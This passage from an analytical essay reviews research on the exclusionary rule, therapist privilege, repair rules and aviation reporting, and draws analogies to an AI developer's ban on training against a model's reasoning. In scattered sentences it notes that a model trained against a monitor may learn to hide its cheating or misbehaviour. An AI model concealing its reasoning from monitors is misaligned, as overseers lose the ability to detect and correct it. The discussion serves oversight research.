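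Researchers also have to trust what officers write down. *The Empiricist's Dilemma* (2011), a post on the criminal-defence blog Simple Justice, describes a scholar named Graham who had heard that police were relying more on inventories and planned to study searches after *Gant*. Graham dropped the project after a police officer advised against it and warned that the recorded numbers would be unreliable.

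In *Police Vehicle Searches and Racial Profiling*, Edwards and Rushin (2022) used records from thirteen agencies in seven states to study vehicle searches that accompany arrests. Because the states' rules on these searches had differed, they compared places where the law became stricter with places where it did not change in the same way. They found no statistically significant change in how often a search accompanied an arrest. They suggested that officers might have used inventory searches and other methods to search many of the same vehicles.

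This result can be reconciled with Boldt and Gizzi's because the two studies counted different things. Boldt and Gizzi sorted searches by the legal reason that officers recorded, whereas Edwards and Rushin counted searches that happened alongside arrests, whatever the reason. If officers stopped writing "incident to arrest" and started writing "inventory", the first count would fall and the second would stay about the same. On that reading, much of the response to *Gant* was a change in the reasons officers recorded rather than in how often they searched. The evidence is not strong enough to be sure, since a modest change can also produce a statistically insignificant result, and the two studies covered different agencies.

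Edwards and Rushin did find a difference by race. After *Gant*, stops, arrests and searches incident to arrest declined more for people of colour than for white people. They hypothesised that officers had been stopping drivers of colour for minor offences in the hope of searching the car, and that *Gant* made this less worthwhile. If they are right, the ruling curbed some speculative policing without increasing assaults on officers or reducing the discovery of contraband.

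An earlier study by Rushin and Edwards also suggests that police respond to such incentives. Washington State had effectively barred pretextual stops, in which an officer uses a minor traffic violation as an excuse to investigate something else, until its highest court relaxed the ban in 2012. The study analysed more than eight million stops by the state patrol and found that stops of drivers of colour then rose relative to stops of white drivers. The increase was concentrated in daylight, when officers can more easily see who is driving, so a general change in traffic or enforcement is a less likely explanation. Like *Gant*, however, the Washington decision changed what police were allowed to do, not the remedy for violations.

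It is less clear how *Gant* could have had much effect through officers' understanding of it. *Police officers' knowledge of Gant*, a 2021 survey that asked officers to apply the decision, reports that 93% had learned about *Gant* in training and 77% had received training in the previous twelve months, but 67% wrongly applied the old *Belton* rule. Nearly half also missed opportunities to search that *Gant* allows. Officers with recent training on vehicle searches were less likely to correctly apply the part about evidence of the crime. Their superiors may not be able to correct them, because *Police Vehicle Searches Incident To Arrest*, a study of police chiefs, found that the chiefs' knowledge of the same law was uneven.

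Officers can follow a departmental instruction, such as towing the car before searching it, without understanding the court case behind it. That may explain why recorded searches changed even though many officers had the law wrong. AI developers could have a similar problem with a training ban. An engineer may know that nobody is supposed to train on a model's reasoning and still not notice that the grader for a new task receives the whole transcript, including the reasoning.

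### How deterrence leaks away

A simple model of an officer's incentives helps show where exclusion has little force. Suppose an officer is considering an illegal search that has probability p of finding something. The arrest and seizure would be worth A to the officer, and a conviction would be worth a further C. Let q be the probability that a judge admits the evidence, and let k be the effort and risk of the search. If we ignore conscience, the officer searches when p(A + qC) exceeds k.

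Exclusion lowers q, which can be enough to prevent the search if the officer cares a lot about convictions. But if pA is already greater than k, the officer will search even when the judge is certain to exclude whatever turns up (q = 0).

Many officers may be in that position. Rubinstein (2024), in *The Prosecutor-Oriented Exclusionary Rule*, argues that officers typically care much more about arresting suspects than about what happens to them in court. Dripps (2010) similarly argues that an arrest can improve an officer's performance evaluation and standing among colleagues, while the officer bears few of the consequences of violating the Fourth Amendment. Slobogin (1999), in *Why Liberals Should Chuck the Exclusionary Rule*, goes further, arguing from behavioural theory that exclusion is structurally unable to deter individual officers from most illegal searches.

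Police sometimes want only to disrupt illegal gambling, take a weapon off the street or intimidate someone. The Supreme Court conceded in *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), in a passage quoted in *The Exclusionary Rule Cases*, that exclusion is "powerless" against police who have no interest in prosecuting. The students who studied Chicago's courts in 1950 suspected this explained why police kept bringing gambling cases that judges threw out. Oaks cites figures from another jurisdiction, where prosecutors charged only 75 of 3,000 women whom police had arrested for prostitution. Police were evidently using arrest as the punishment, which a rule about trials could hardly affect.

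Garoupa and Mungan (2020), in *The Exclusionary Rule Revisited*, use an economic model to show that excluding more evidence can backfire by leading police to search more. The usual assumption is that they would search less, because each search is worth less to them. A made-up example shows one way searches could increase. Suppose a department wants ten convictions a month and one search in five finds usable evidence, so it needs 50 searches. If judges begin to exclude half of what it finds, it needs 100 searches for the same ten convictions. It might decide that this is too much work and settle for fewer convictions, or it might search twice as many people.

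Garoupa and Mungan also show that an officer who expects to lose evidence in court may give up on a legal search and harass the suspect instead. In their model, lawmakers who ignore this possibility exclude too much evidence. The model does not establish that either effect is common, and measuring them would require data on searches and harassment that police have little reason to collect.

Officers can also keep q high by lying. An officer who found drugs by illegally searching a man's pockets can testify that the man dropped them on the pavement as the police approached. The drugs are then admissible, and nothing in the court record suggests that the search was unlawful. A Cato Institute review (2024) concluded that police routinely give false testimony and file false reports to get around constitutional protections, and are rarely punished. Chicago Appleseed's *Fear and Silence* (2023)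 describes police perjury as an "open secret" in the courts of Cook County, which includes Chicago. Everyone interviewed for it named the courts' "collective culture", which covers relations among police, prosecutors and judges, as the strongest reason the perjury continues.

Nobody has a good estimate of how often this happens. Chicago Tribune's *Police perjury* (2015) cites a survey in which Chicago prosecutors, judges and defence lawyers put false police testimony at about 20%, but calls the survey "not especially scientific". The respondents were guessing about lies that had mostly gone undetected. The exclusionary rule gives officers a particular reason to lie about how they found something, but it isn't to blame for every lie, because an officer who wants a conviction may also lie about what the suspect did.

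Perjury also undermines the studies that count motions to suppress. If judges begin to exclude less evidence, officers may be obeying the law more often or lying about their searches more convincingly, and the court figures look the same either way. Similarly, a monitor's suspicion score may fall because the model misbehaves less or because it hides its misbehavior better.

The nearest equivalent for the developer's staff is a false account of where a correction came from. If a company's training ban had an exception for independent sources, an engineer who found a problem by reading the model's reasoning could easily claim that an ordinary check of the files had revealed it. The company could guard against this by logging who opened which transcripts and when. That log would be a better record than a judge usually has of what an officer saw in the street.

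Some officers switch tactics when one is restricted, as they seem to have done after *Gant*, and the replacement can be worse. Lewis (2025), in *Illegal Data*, reprints the abstract of a study by Courtenay Monroe, Sophia Hatz and Kristine Eck on stun devices such as Tasers. They compared changes over time in how strictly federal appeals courts treated the use of these devices, and found that changes in strictness were associated with more fatal shootings by police. The obvious explanation is that some officers who felt less free to use a stun device used a gun. These rulings concerned excessive force, where exclusion is of little use because the victim's complaint is about an injury, not evidence. The study is one of the more careful recent attempts to identify the effect of court decisions on police, but it is relevant to exclusion only as a warning that officers may switch tactics.

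### Prosecutors and police chiefs

If officers care little about convictions, the exclusionary rule might still work through prosecutors, who do. Rubinstein argues that the rule is best understood as directed at prosecutors, and that courts and scholars have been wrong to focus on officers. Prosecutors lose cases when judges exclude evidence, know search law much better than most officers do, and can influence the police without formal authority over them. Many have used that influence to promote lawful searches, while others have stayed passive. Rubinstein therefore proposes changes in legal doctrine, politics and professional ethics to give more prosecutors a reason to act.

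The idea dates back to at least 1950, when the legal scholar Francis Allen, quoted by Oaks, suggested that the rule puts officers under pressure from the people responsible for securing convictions. Washington's practice of reviewing charges in advance also fits, because prosecutors there were acting on exclusion before any judge had ruled. But a prosecutor who quietly drops a bad case protects the office's record and may not teach the police anything, since the arresting officer may never learn why the case was dropped. *Empowering the Exclusionary Rule* (Nir, 2020) proposes improving police searches with data from motions to suppress, which would at least give police that information. Rubinstein's argument rests on incentives and on examples of active prosecutors. Testing it would require comparing searches in places where prosecutors work closely with police and places where they do not.

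Police chiefs could play a similar part, as Ginsburg and Brennan expected in their dissents. Dripps recounts that Scalia, in *Hudson v. Michigan*, cited the historian Samuel Walker as evidence that police had become more professional and therefore needed less deterrence. Walker protested in the *Los Angeles Times* that the exclusionary rule was part of the reason they had improved. If he is right, removing the rule because police have improved could undo some of the improvement. Slobogin, however, thinks exclusion works poorly at the level of departments too. Police education, pay, technology and politics all changed over the same decades, so we can't tell from history alone how much of the improvement came from one rule.

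### How much deterrence to expect

Exclusion probably has some effect on police. Officers who build cases for trial say that it changes what they do. Raymond Atkins and Paul Rubin found that crime rose after *Mapp* in the states where it imposed the rule. If they are right, police there changed something, though they may have given up lawful searches as well as unlawful ones. The evidence supports a modest effect, mostly in cases where someone wants a conviction and knows the law, but it gives no reliable estimate of how many illegal searches the rule prevents.

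A better test would vary the remedy while keeping the prohibition the same. Some state courts have rejected *Leon*'s good-faith exception under their own constitutions, so the same defective warrant can lead to exclusion in one state but not in another. Researchers could compare how carefully police prepare warrant applications in the two groups of states. This comparison would still leave out warrantless searches, which officers have the most opportunity to hide.

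The deterrence rationale therefore gives a training ban limited support. A ban removes one benefit of making a model's reasoning look better, but engineers who want to release a model quickly may get that benefit in other ways, such as choosing the trained version with the cleanest transcripts. They are more likely to obey the ban if they answer to colleagues who need the reasoning to remain trustworthy, such as the staff who must use monitoring results to show that a model is safe enough to release. Those colleagues would be in roughly the same position as Rubinstein's prosecutors, and they would need enough authority to delay a release when the evidence has become unusable.

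## What exclusion costs in lost evidence and convictions

Even a weak deterrent may be worth having if it does little harm. The most obvious harm is that exclusion lets some guilty defendants go free, and since the late 1970s several researchers have counted how often this happens. Their figures range from 0.2% to more than 30%, partly because they divided by different totals.

A case can fail because the police release the suspect, a prosecutor declines to bring charges, or a judge excludes the evidence and leaves too little for a conviction. No study followed a large group of suspects through all of these stages.

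### The federal count

The General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, examined 38 federal prosecutors' offices over two months in 1978. Its report, *Impact of the Exclusionary Rule on Federal Criminal Prosecutions* (1979), found that 11% of charged defendants tried to have evidence excluded because of a search. Prosecutors cited a search problem as the reason for only 0.4% of the defendants they declined to charge.

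The National Institute of Justice's *The Effects of the Exclusionary Rule* (1982) gives the totals behind that last figure. Prosecutors reviewed about 9,400 arrests and rejected 4,324, so 0.4% of rejections is about 17 arrests, or roughly 0.2% of those reviewed.

Exclusion did matter in the few cases where it happened. The conviction rate was over 84% when a judge refused to exclude evidence and about 50% when a judge excluded it. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court, cited this drop in a brief for *Illinois v. Gates* (1983). But the legal scholar Thomas Davies (1983) points out in *A Hard Look at What We Know (and Still Need to Learn)* that the brief omitted how rarely this happened. Judges had excluded evidence in only 1.3% of prosecuted cases, so the government lost at most about 1% of its prosecutions because of exclusion.

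The federal figures are a poor guide to ordinary crime. Much of the federal caseload at the time was embezzlement, fraud and forgery, which seldom involve a disputed search, and state courts handled about 90% of criminal cases.

### One set of California records, two answers

The National Institute of Justice, the research arm of the US Justice Department, looked at state cases instead. From 1976 to 1979, police in California referred 520,993 felony complaints (accusations of serious crime) to local prosecutors, who rejected 86,033 of them. In 4,130 of the rejected cases, the main recorded reason was an illegal search. The Institute calculated that these cases made up 4.8% of the rejections, twelve times the federal rate, and concluded that exclusion had a "major impact" on state prosecutions.

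Davies called that conclusion misleading and exaggerated. The share of criminals the rule lets go should be calculated from all felony arrests, including the great majority that prosecutors accepted. That share is 4,130 of 520,993 arrests, or 0.8%.

Both calculations are correct, but the Institute's percentage can change even when the rule's effect does not. Davies gives a made-up example in which a prosecutor receives 10,000 arrests and rejects 2,000 of them. Of these, 100 involve illegal searches, 1,000 involve witnesses who failed to appear, and 900 have other problems. Illegal searches therefore account for 5% of the rejections. If the office persuades half of the missing witnesses to appear, it rejects only 1,500 arrests, and the same 100 search cases make up almost 7% of them. The rule's effect seems to have grown, although it still leads to the rejection of 1% of all arrests.

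The Institute's local figures contain a real example.

| Prosecutors' office | Cases rejected over searches | Share of rejected cases | Share of all cases reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of California, 1976–79 | 4,130 | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| San Diego County, 1980 | 327 | 8.5% | 2.3% |
| Pomona, Los Angeles County, 1981 | 58 | 11.8% | 5.1% |
| Central Operations, Los Angeles County, 1981 sample | 63 | 14.6% | 4.7% |

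Illegal searches were a bigger problem in Central Operations than in Pomona by the Institute's measure, but a slightly smaller one as a share of all cases reviewed. Pomona's prosecutors rejected more of their cases for other reasons, which made the search cases there look less important.

The Institute's director defended its use of rejected cases as the base, saying that the exclusionary rule is more likely to apply to them. Davies replied that this was like estimating the share of Democratic voters by asking only union members. The 4.8% could help a chief prosecutor understand why cases fail, but it wouldn't help a judge weigh the rule's harms against its benefits. Even Potter Stewart, a retired Supreme Court justice who defended the rule, mistook the figure for a share of all felony cases, writing that search problems had led California to decline 4.8% of them.

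An AI developer that reports how much misbehaviour a training ban leaves uncorrected will have to choose between similar totals, such as the number of attempts its monitor flagged and the number of all attempts in the training run.

The most alarming number in the dispute came from the two Los Angeles offices, where prosecutors rejected 37 of 114 drug cases in one and 42 of 145 in the other because of searches. The Institute concluded that prosecutors had rejected 30% of felony drug arrests, and Edwin Meese, an adviser to President Reagan, repeated in the *New York Times* that prosecutors lost a third of all drug cases because of the rule. This time the denominator was reasonable, since it was meant to include every drug case the offices reviewed, but the sample was small and may have been incomplete. Davies found that prosecutors across the state rejected only 2.4% of drug arrests because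 of searches.

Davies offered some reasons for the gap. Prosecutors, who have a professional interest in limiting the rule, had classified the Los Angeles cases themselves without precise guidelines. Drug cases also made up only about a tenth of the total in these offices, compared with a fifth of felony arrests statewide. Davies suspected that the count had missed many drug cases that the offices had sent to another agency to prosecute as minor offences. If so, the true rate there might have been between 5% and 10%. This estimate is partly guesswork, but the statewide figure is clearly the better guide to the state as a whole.

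### Losses at later stages

Davies estimated that California lost about 2.35% of felony arrests because of illegal searches, counting releases by police and dismissals by courts as well as rejections by prosecutors. Davies considered this a high estimate because some of the samples behind it may not have been typical. For example, the Institute's information on releases by police came from a single month in San Diego and seems to have included only about 11 people released because of a search.

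Other errors make the loss look too small. The Institute counted a case only if a search problem was the main reason for rejecting it, but a prosecutor who could not use the drugs might instead write "insufficient evidence". The state's records also omitted about 30% of felony arrests. If the missing arrests resembled the others, counting them would raise the number of people affected but not the percentages. Davies estimated that California prosecutors rejected about 2,050 arrests because of search problems in 1981.

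Exclusion can also reduce the punishment of defendants who are convicted, because a prosecutor who fears losing the evidence may offer a lighter sentence in return for a guilty plea. In *Societal Cost of the Exclusionary Rule*, Nardulli (1983) looked for this effect in about 7,500 cases from nine medium-sized counties in Illinois, Michigan and Pennsylvania. Defendants who tried and failed to exclude physical evidence got no real reduction in their sentences, but those who had challenged a confession did. This does not rule out concessions that prosecutors made before a judge ruled.

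Prosecutors in the nine counties lost 46 cases because evidence was excluded, about 0.6% of the total. Even that number covers three exclusionary rules, including those for confessions and eyewitness identifications. Most of the 46 involved first offenders or crimes that would have brought less than six months in prison. But the cases came from the courts, so the study would have missed suspects whom police or prosecutors had already let go. Nardulli also deliberately avoided the largest counties.

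In *Search Warrants, Motions to Suppress, and "Lost Cases"*, Uchida and Bynum (1991) studied searches with warrants in seven cities. Twenty-one defendants, or 1.5% of the sample, went free because a judge excluded evidence. The charges included possessing cocaine, possessing less than an ounce of marijuana, obscenity and dealing in small amounts of stolen property.

The denominator again probably explains why this rate is higher than Nardulli's. Every case in the later study began with a search warrant, whereas many of Nardulli's cases probably involved no search that anyone could challenge. Otherwise, we might expect a lower rate for searches with a warrant, since a judge has already approved them and in some of the cities a prosecutor had checked the application too. The later study also leaves out searches without a warrant, where officers have to judge the law for themselves.

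The Supreme Court knew about Davies's estimates when it decided *Leon*. White answered in a footnote that small percentages can conceal a large number of freed felons. Lowell Jensen, a senior Justice Department official, had already made the same argument about the 4,130 Californians, without mentioning that the figure covered four years. White's point is fair, but the number of people freed doesn't measure harm either. The harm depends on what they had done and whether a lawful investigation would have caught them.

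### Who went free, and whether to blame exclusion

Of the 4,130 cases that California prosecutors rejected over searches, 71.5% were drug cases, 12 were rape cases and 4 were murder cases. In data that Davies obtained for 1978 to 1981, just over half of the drug cases were for simple possession. Critics of the exclusionary rule nevertheless often described the defendants it helped as violent. Davies quotes Vice President George Bush, who complained in 1981 of "a brutal murderer" acquitted by "deft use of the exclusionary rule."

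The Institute argued that many of these people were nevertheless dangerous. It followed 2,141 defendants whom prosecutors let go in 1976 and 1977, and found that police rearrested 46% of them within two years. Those rearrested accounted for 1,270 felony arrests, more than half for non-drug offenses. Davies calculated from the same data that police rearrested fewer than 7% of the original group for a violent felony.

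Neither figure shows how many crimes the prosecutions would have prevented. Not everyone who is arrested is convicted, and many people convicted of a minor drug offence would have been free again well before the two years ended. A better study would have compared these defendants with similar people whom the state prosecuted.

It is also unclear how many of the losses exclusion caused. Suppose police search three flats illegally and find drugs in each. In the first case, they had enough evidence for a warrant but didn't bother to get one. If they had obeyed the law, they would probably have had the drugs and a conviction, so exclusion is responsible for the loss. In the second, they had only a hunch, and if they had obeyed the law they would have found nothing, with or without exclusion. In the third, they only wanted to take the drugs off the street and did not expect a conviction, so exclusion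 took away little that they wanted.

Defenders of the rule believe the hunch case is typical. Bandes (2018) repeats Brennan's argument from *Leon* that these losses come from the Fourth Amendment itself, and Potter Stewart thought the argument applied to many cases. That seems plausible for street searches, where officers often act on little information, but less plausible when police make a mistake in an otherwise strong investigation.

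Davies complained that studies of lost arrests did not separate genuine investigations from arbitrary searches, harassment or attempts to seize contraband. Counts that combine them overstate how many convictions are lost because of exclusion, although incomplete records lead to undercounting. The available evidence suggests that exclusion leads to the loss of a small percentage of felony arrests, with a higher percentage for drug crimes and a very low one for violent crimes.

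### Searches that police never make

None of these studies counts the criminals who go uncaught because exclusion leads police to search less. The Institute acknowledged that it had no data on searches police never began.

*Effects of Criminal Procedure on Crime Rates* (Atkins and Rubin, 2003) tried to measure this loss through crime rates. At the time of *Mapp*, 24 states already excluded illegally obtained evidence and 24 admitted it. The paper compared how crime changed in the two groups. It also controlled for other factors, such as the characteristics of each state's population, according to a newspaper article by Rubin excerpted in Prairie Pundit's *The high cost of the exclusionary rule* (2009).

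They found that *Mapp* increased crime in the states that had to change, from 3% for larceny (ordinary theft) to 30% for assault. The effect was mainly in smaller cities. They attribute it to police replacing some searches with methods the police considered less effective, which left criminals with less to fear.

If these estimates are right, the increase in crime matters far more than the cases prosecutors lose. In four years, California prosecutors rejected only 134 assault cases because of searches, which could hardly raise assaults by 30%. Nearly all the increase would have to come from changes in what police did before an arrest.

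The result for assault is also the hardest to believe. Police seldom need to search anyone to solve an assault, because the victim can usually describe what happened. James Q. Wilson, a political scientist who criticised the exclusionary rule, wrote in a passage that Davies quotes that it would be a mistake to blame the rule for much of the rise in crime, and that few prosecutions for muggings, burglaries or robberies involve searches that a defendant could challenge. Atkins and Rubin could reply that police who search fewer people also take fewer weapons off the street, which might lead to more assaults. That would explain some increase, but 30% seems like a lot to attribute to it.

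The comparison between states has weaknesses too. The states that admitted illegal evidence until 1961 were not a random half of the country, and crime rates changed a lot during the 1960s. Anything else that raised crime faster in those states could look like an effect of *Mapp* if the controls missed it. The Court also expanded defendants' rights to a lawyer and to silence in the same decade. Atkins and Rubin studied those decisions separately and found smaller increases in crime, but the effects of changes made so close together are hard to separate. Crime statistics also depend on police records, so better record-keeping could look like an increase in crime.

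Bradley Canon studied arrests for drugs, weapons and gambling, the offences where searches matter most. According to the Institute, Canon compared 19 large cities before and after *Mapp* and found clear changes in some, but these did not seem related to the exclusionary rule. This does not contradict Atkins and Rubin, who found most of their effect in smaller cities, but it means the big-city records don't show the change in policing on which their explanation depends. Garoupa and Mungan's model, in which exclusion can lead police to search more, is another reason not to assume that searches fell.

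Even if crime did rise, exclusion may not be the cause. Rubin proposed replacing it with lawsuits that make police departments pay damages for illegal searches. David Gold replied in *Exclusion or Damages* (Dorf on Law, 2009) that damages would reduce police budgets, so departments might catch fewer criminals and deter fewer crimes. Any remedy that makes police obey the Fourth Amendment will prevent some searches that would have found evidence. Exclusion does extra harm only if it also discourages lawful searches, or discourages them more than damages would. Atkins and Rubin's comparison cannot separate the lawful searches police gave up from the unlawful ones.

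### How missing evidence can hurt innocent defendants

Exclusion lets some guilty people escape punishment, but the legal scholar Tonja Jacobi argues that it can also harm the innocent. Jurors who expect evidence to be missing may give less weight to its absence, so an innocent defendant benefits less when the police have found nothing.

Suppose a man is on trial for armed robbery and the prosecutor shows the jury no gun. Suppose also that police find a gun on 80% of guilty suspects and never on an innocent one, and that the other evidence makes the odds of guilt 10 to 1. If courts exclude no evidence, jurors would expect to see no gun in the trials of 20% of guilty defendants and all innocent ones. The absence of a gun therefore reduces the odds to 2 to 1, a 67% probability of guilt.

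Suppose jurors think judges exclude a quarter of the guns that police find. They would then expect to see no gun with 40% of guilty defendants, because 20% had none and a judge excluded the guns of another 20%. When jurors see no gun, the odds of guilt fall only to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. An innocent man therefore looks more guilty than he would if jurors thought judges excluded no guns, even though his case is the same.

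The size of this effect depends on how often jurors think judges exclude evidence. If they thought judges excluded only 1% of guns, the probability of guilt would rise by less than one percentage point. Jurors would do the most harm if they greatly overestimated this rate, so exaggerated claims about the rule could hurt innocent defendants.

*Do exclusionary rules convict the innocent?* (Dharmapala, Garoupa and McAdams, 2013) models how juries respond to exclusion. In the model, the effect on convictions depends on how rational jurors are and what motivates the prosecutor. If the police had found no gun, for example, a prosecutor who wanted to convict only guilty people might drop the case, but one who wanted to win whether or not the defendant was guilty might exploit the jury's suspicion that a gun had been found and excluded.

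A defence lawyer who discussed the argument on Simple Justice (2011) thought that some jurors probably imagine hidden evidence, since lawyers who talk to jurors after a verdict often hear strange theories. The lawyer doubted that telling jurors not to speculate would help much, but thought abolishing exclusion would be a wildly excessive response. Exclusion can also make trials more accurate when it keeps out a coerced confession or an identification that police prompted. None of this shows how often jurors convict because of evidence they only imagined.

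Innocent defendants may also suffer because motions to exclude evidence take up their lawyers' time. A poorly paid defence lawyer who spends an afternoon challenging a search cannot use it to look for an alibi witness. GAO found that these motions used only modest resources compared with the whole justice system, but that average could hide serious harm to an individual client.

Exclusion itself causes the harm that Jacobi describes. If police obeyed the search rules and judges had nothing to exclude, jurors would have no reason to imagine a hidden gun. A training ban should not have this drawback, because it hides nothing from the people who read a model's reasoning. If the ban works as intended, they can still treat the absence of a plan to cheat as some evidence that the model did not cheat. Training against the monitor could put a well-behaved model in the innocent defendant's position,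 because a model that had learned to hide its cheating would show no plan to cheat either.

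## Evidence rules that protect disclosure: therapy, repairs and air safety

American law also excludes some properly obtained evidence. A patient's words to a therapist, a shop's repairs after an accident and a pilot's report of a mistake can all be informative, but lawmakers and judges restrict their use on the signal-preservation rationale. That rationale holds only if people would otherwise confide, repair and report less.

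### What a therapist can keep from a court

In June 1991 Mary Lu Redmond, a police officer in Illinois, answered a call about a fight and shot Ricky Allen dead. Redmond said Allen had been about to stab a man with a butcher knife. Allen's relatives said he was unarmed, and his estate sued. Its lawyers learned that Redmond had since attended about 50 counselling sessions with Karen Beyer, a licensed clinical social worker, and asked for Beyer's notes. Redmond and Beyer refused to disclose them, even after the trial judge ordered them to. The judge told the jurors they could presume that the notes would have hurt Redmond's case, and they awarded the estate $545,000.

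In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), seven of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices held that Redmond and Beyer had been entitled to refuse. Justice John Paul Stevens reasoned that therapy works only if patients talk frankly about things that could disgrace them, and that the mere possibility of disclosure may stop them. He also thought courts would gain little by rejecting a privilege (a right to keep something out of evidence), because without one, much of the evidence that people like Allen's relatives want "is unlikely to come into being".

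Stevens's argument depends on how many patients would talk without a privilege. Suppose 100 patients would admit some fault to a therapist if they had a privilege. If only 10 of them would do so without it, the privilege deprives courts of 10 admissions. If 90 would, courts lose 90 admissions and the argument fails.

The privilege covers confidential conversations during diagnosis or treatment, along with the therapist's notes. It does not cover the events themselves, so Allen's side could still question Redmond about the shooting and call witnesses. A patient can waive the privilege, and it doesn't protect everything a patient tells a counsellor. *Psychotherapist-Patient Privilege* (2006), a case note in a psychiatry journal, describes a confession that a federal court admitted because the defendant had made it outside the course of treatment.

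Stevens added in a footnote that the privilege must give way when only the therapist's disclosure can avert a serious threat of harm. Federal courts have since disagreed about this, according to a treatise chapter also called *Psychotherapist-Patient Privilege*. Some recognise an exception for dangerous patients, while others reject one because a duty to warn a possible victim is different from permission to testify in court.

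But Stevens rejected the court of appeals' proposal that judges weigh each patient's privacy against the need for the evidence. He reasoned that patients have to know in advance whether their words will be protected, and he quoted an earlier decision that an uncertain privilege is "little better than no privilege at all."

Scalia, dissenting, wrote that the privilege would cause "occasional injustice", often to a person left unable to prove a valid claim. He asked how psychotherapy had become a thriving practice before the privilege existed if patients will not talk without one. He doubted that many patients have lawsuits in mind and said the majority had no evidence that they do. Stevens had cited only studies listed in the briefs of psychiatrists' and psychologists' associations, which had an obvious interest in the outcome.

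### What patients know about the privilege

Some evidence already existed from Texas, which had no such privilege until 1979. In *The Privilege Study*, Shuman and Weiner (1982) looked for effects of the new law. They surveyed 79 psychiatric patients, 84 psychiatrists, 48 judges and 121 adults taking evening classes, all in or around Dallas.

The patients had been in therapy for a median of three years, yet 73% of them did not know about the privilege or thought Texas had none. Most (96%) said they relied strongly on the psychiatrist's ethics to protect their privacy, and only 12% said they relied strongly on a law. Only 8% said they would have sought treatment earlier if they had known of such a law. About 40% had withheld something from their psychiatrist, mostly about sex, and Shuman and Weiner thought these patients feared the psychiatrist's judgment more than a court's. More than half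 of the psychiatrists did not know about the law either, and one judge read it for the first time during the interview.

Insurance records did not show a rush of new patients. Blue Cross/Blue Shield of Texas received 10,829 claims for first psychiatric interviews in 1977, 8,560 in 1978 and 9,682 in 1980, the first full year of the privilege.

The students' answers give Stevens more support. The questionnaire asked which subjects they would discuss with a therapist if a privilege applied, and then which they would discuss if a court could make the therapist testify.

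| Subject | Would discuss with a privilege | Would discuss without one |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding | 86% | 49% |
| Failure at work | 84% | 48% |
| Physical violence | 83% | 57% |
| Theft | 77% | 57% |
| Cheating on income tax | 76% | 59% |
| Sexual fantasies | 67% | 55% |
| Masturbation | 61% | 51% |

Average willingness to disclose across all topics fell from 76% to 53%. Shuman and Weiner emphasise the large declines for topics with legal consequences, but willingness to discuss failure at work, which is not a crime, fell about as much as willingness to discuss speeding. When the questionnaire warned them about courts, the students were still willing to disclose about 70% as much as before. If real patients behaved the same way, they would make most of the admissions that the privilege keeps from juries even without it.

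The warning probably also exaggerated the effect, because most patients never think about a court. Shuman and Weiner make this objection to an earlier *Yale Law Journal* survey, in which 71% of lay people said they would be less likely to tell a therapist everything if the therapist might have to repeat it in court.

The patients' answers have the opposite bias. Everyone in that group had already entered therapy, so the study missed anyone scared away by the lack of a privilege. The psychiatrists also handed out the forms themselves, and only half came back. Patients may know more now, because by 1992 professional codes called for therapists to explain the limits of confidentiality at the start of therapy.

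Such explanations can make people more guarded. In 1976, California's highest court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients threaten. In a later *Stanford Law Review* survey, nearly a quarter of therapists had noticed patients becoming reluctant to discuss violence once told that confidentiality might end. Shuman and Weiner also describe a 1978 survey experiment that asked people about frequent marijuana use. The share who refused to answer was 3.1% among those given an absolute promise of confidentiality, 7.5% among those given no promise, and 10.6% among those given a qualified one. These differences are small, but they suggest Stevens was right to worry about uncertain promises, which may mainly remind people of the risk.

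The privilege therefore seems to protect candour among people who know about it and have something to fear from a court. In Texas in the early 1980s, few patients knew about it.

### Repairs after an accident

The Federal Rules of Evidence's *Rule 407. Subsequent Remedial Measures* covers steps that would have made an injury less likely but were taken after it happened. The injured party cannot use such steps to prove negligence, other culpable conduct, a defect in a product or the need for a warning. Crushendo's study aid *FRE 407* gives the example of a store that puts down non-slip mats after a customer falls. The customer cannot use the mats to show that the store had been careless.

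The customer can still use them for other purposes. If the store's manager testifies that mats were not feasible, the customer's lawyer can point to the ones now on the floor. The lawyer may also use a repair to prove who owned or controlled the place, if the other side disputes it. A committee note in the U.S. Code (2010) explains that the rule applies only to measures taken after the injury, so a manufacturer that redesigns a machine after selling it but before anyone is hurt cannot use it to keep the redesign from the jury.

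The drafters gave two reasons for the rule. A repair is weak evidence of fault, because a careful owner may also make one after a pure accident. The rule is also meant to avoid discouraging people from making things safer. The first reason does not depend on incentives, so it would justify some caution about treating repairs as evidence of fault even if nobody knew about the rule.

A treatise chapter called *Rationale* questions the second reason. After someone falls on a dangerous staircase, an owner who asks a lawyer whether to repair it will probably be told to do so, because if someone else falls, the next plaintiff can use the first accident to prove that the owner knew of the danger. Fear of a second lawsuit may therefore be enough to make the owner repair it. The chapter also cites a 2010 Arizona decision in which the court reasoned that owners who don't know of any past accident may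 still hesitate to make repairs, in case a repair helps some unknown claimant. Both arguments are plausible, and only comparing how often people make repairs under different rules could show which matters more.

Rule 407 fits the signal-preservation rationale less closely than *Jaffee* does, because it protects the act of making something safer and protects information only incidentally.

### Reports from pilots and controllers

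In December 1974 a Trans World Airlines flight hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, responded in 1975 with a program for reporting hazards. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, explains that few people used it. Pilots' and other aviation organisations distrusted the FAA, which could punish the people it asked to report. The FAA therefore brought in the space agency, NASA, to receive the reports, and the organisations agreed to support the scheme in return for promises of anonymity and immunity. These changes came together, so we can't tell from this history which of them made the difference.

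Under the current terms in the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), NASA removes identifying details from reports and passes on what it learns so that the FAA can correct hazards. The FAA may not use a report, or information derived from it, in an enforcement action, but it can still act on a violation that it discovers from another source.

A separate waiver covers some of those cases. Suppose a pilot enters restricted airspace by mistake and a controller notices. The FAA can find that the pilot broke the rules, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the pilot reported the incident to NASA within ten days. The waiver applies only if the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and was the pilot's first in five years. NASA returns a stamped strip from the form to the pilot as proof of filing.

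Reports about crimes and accidents get neither protection. NASA tells people not to submit them and forwards any that arrive to the authorities with the reporter's name. Accidents usually leave wreckage and witnesses, so investigators need voluntary confessions less.

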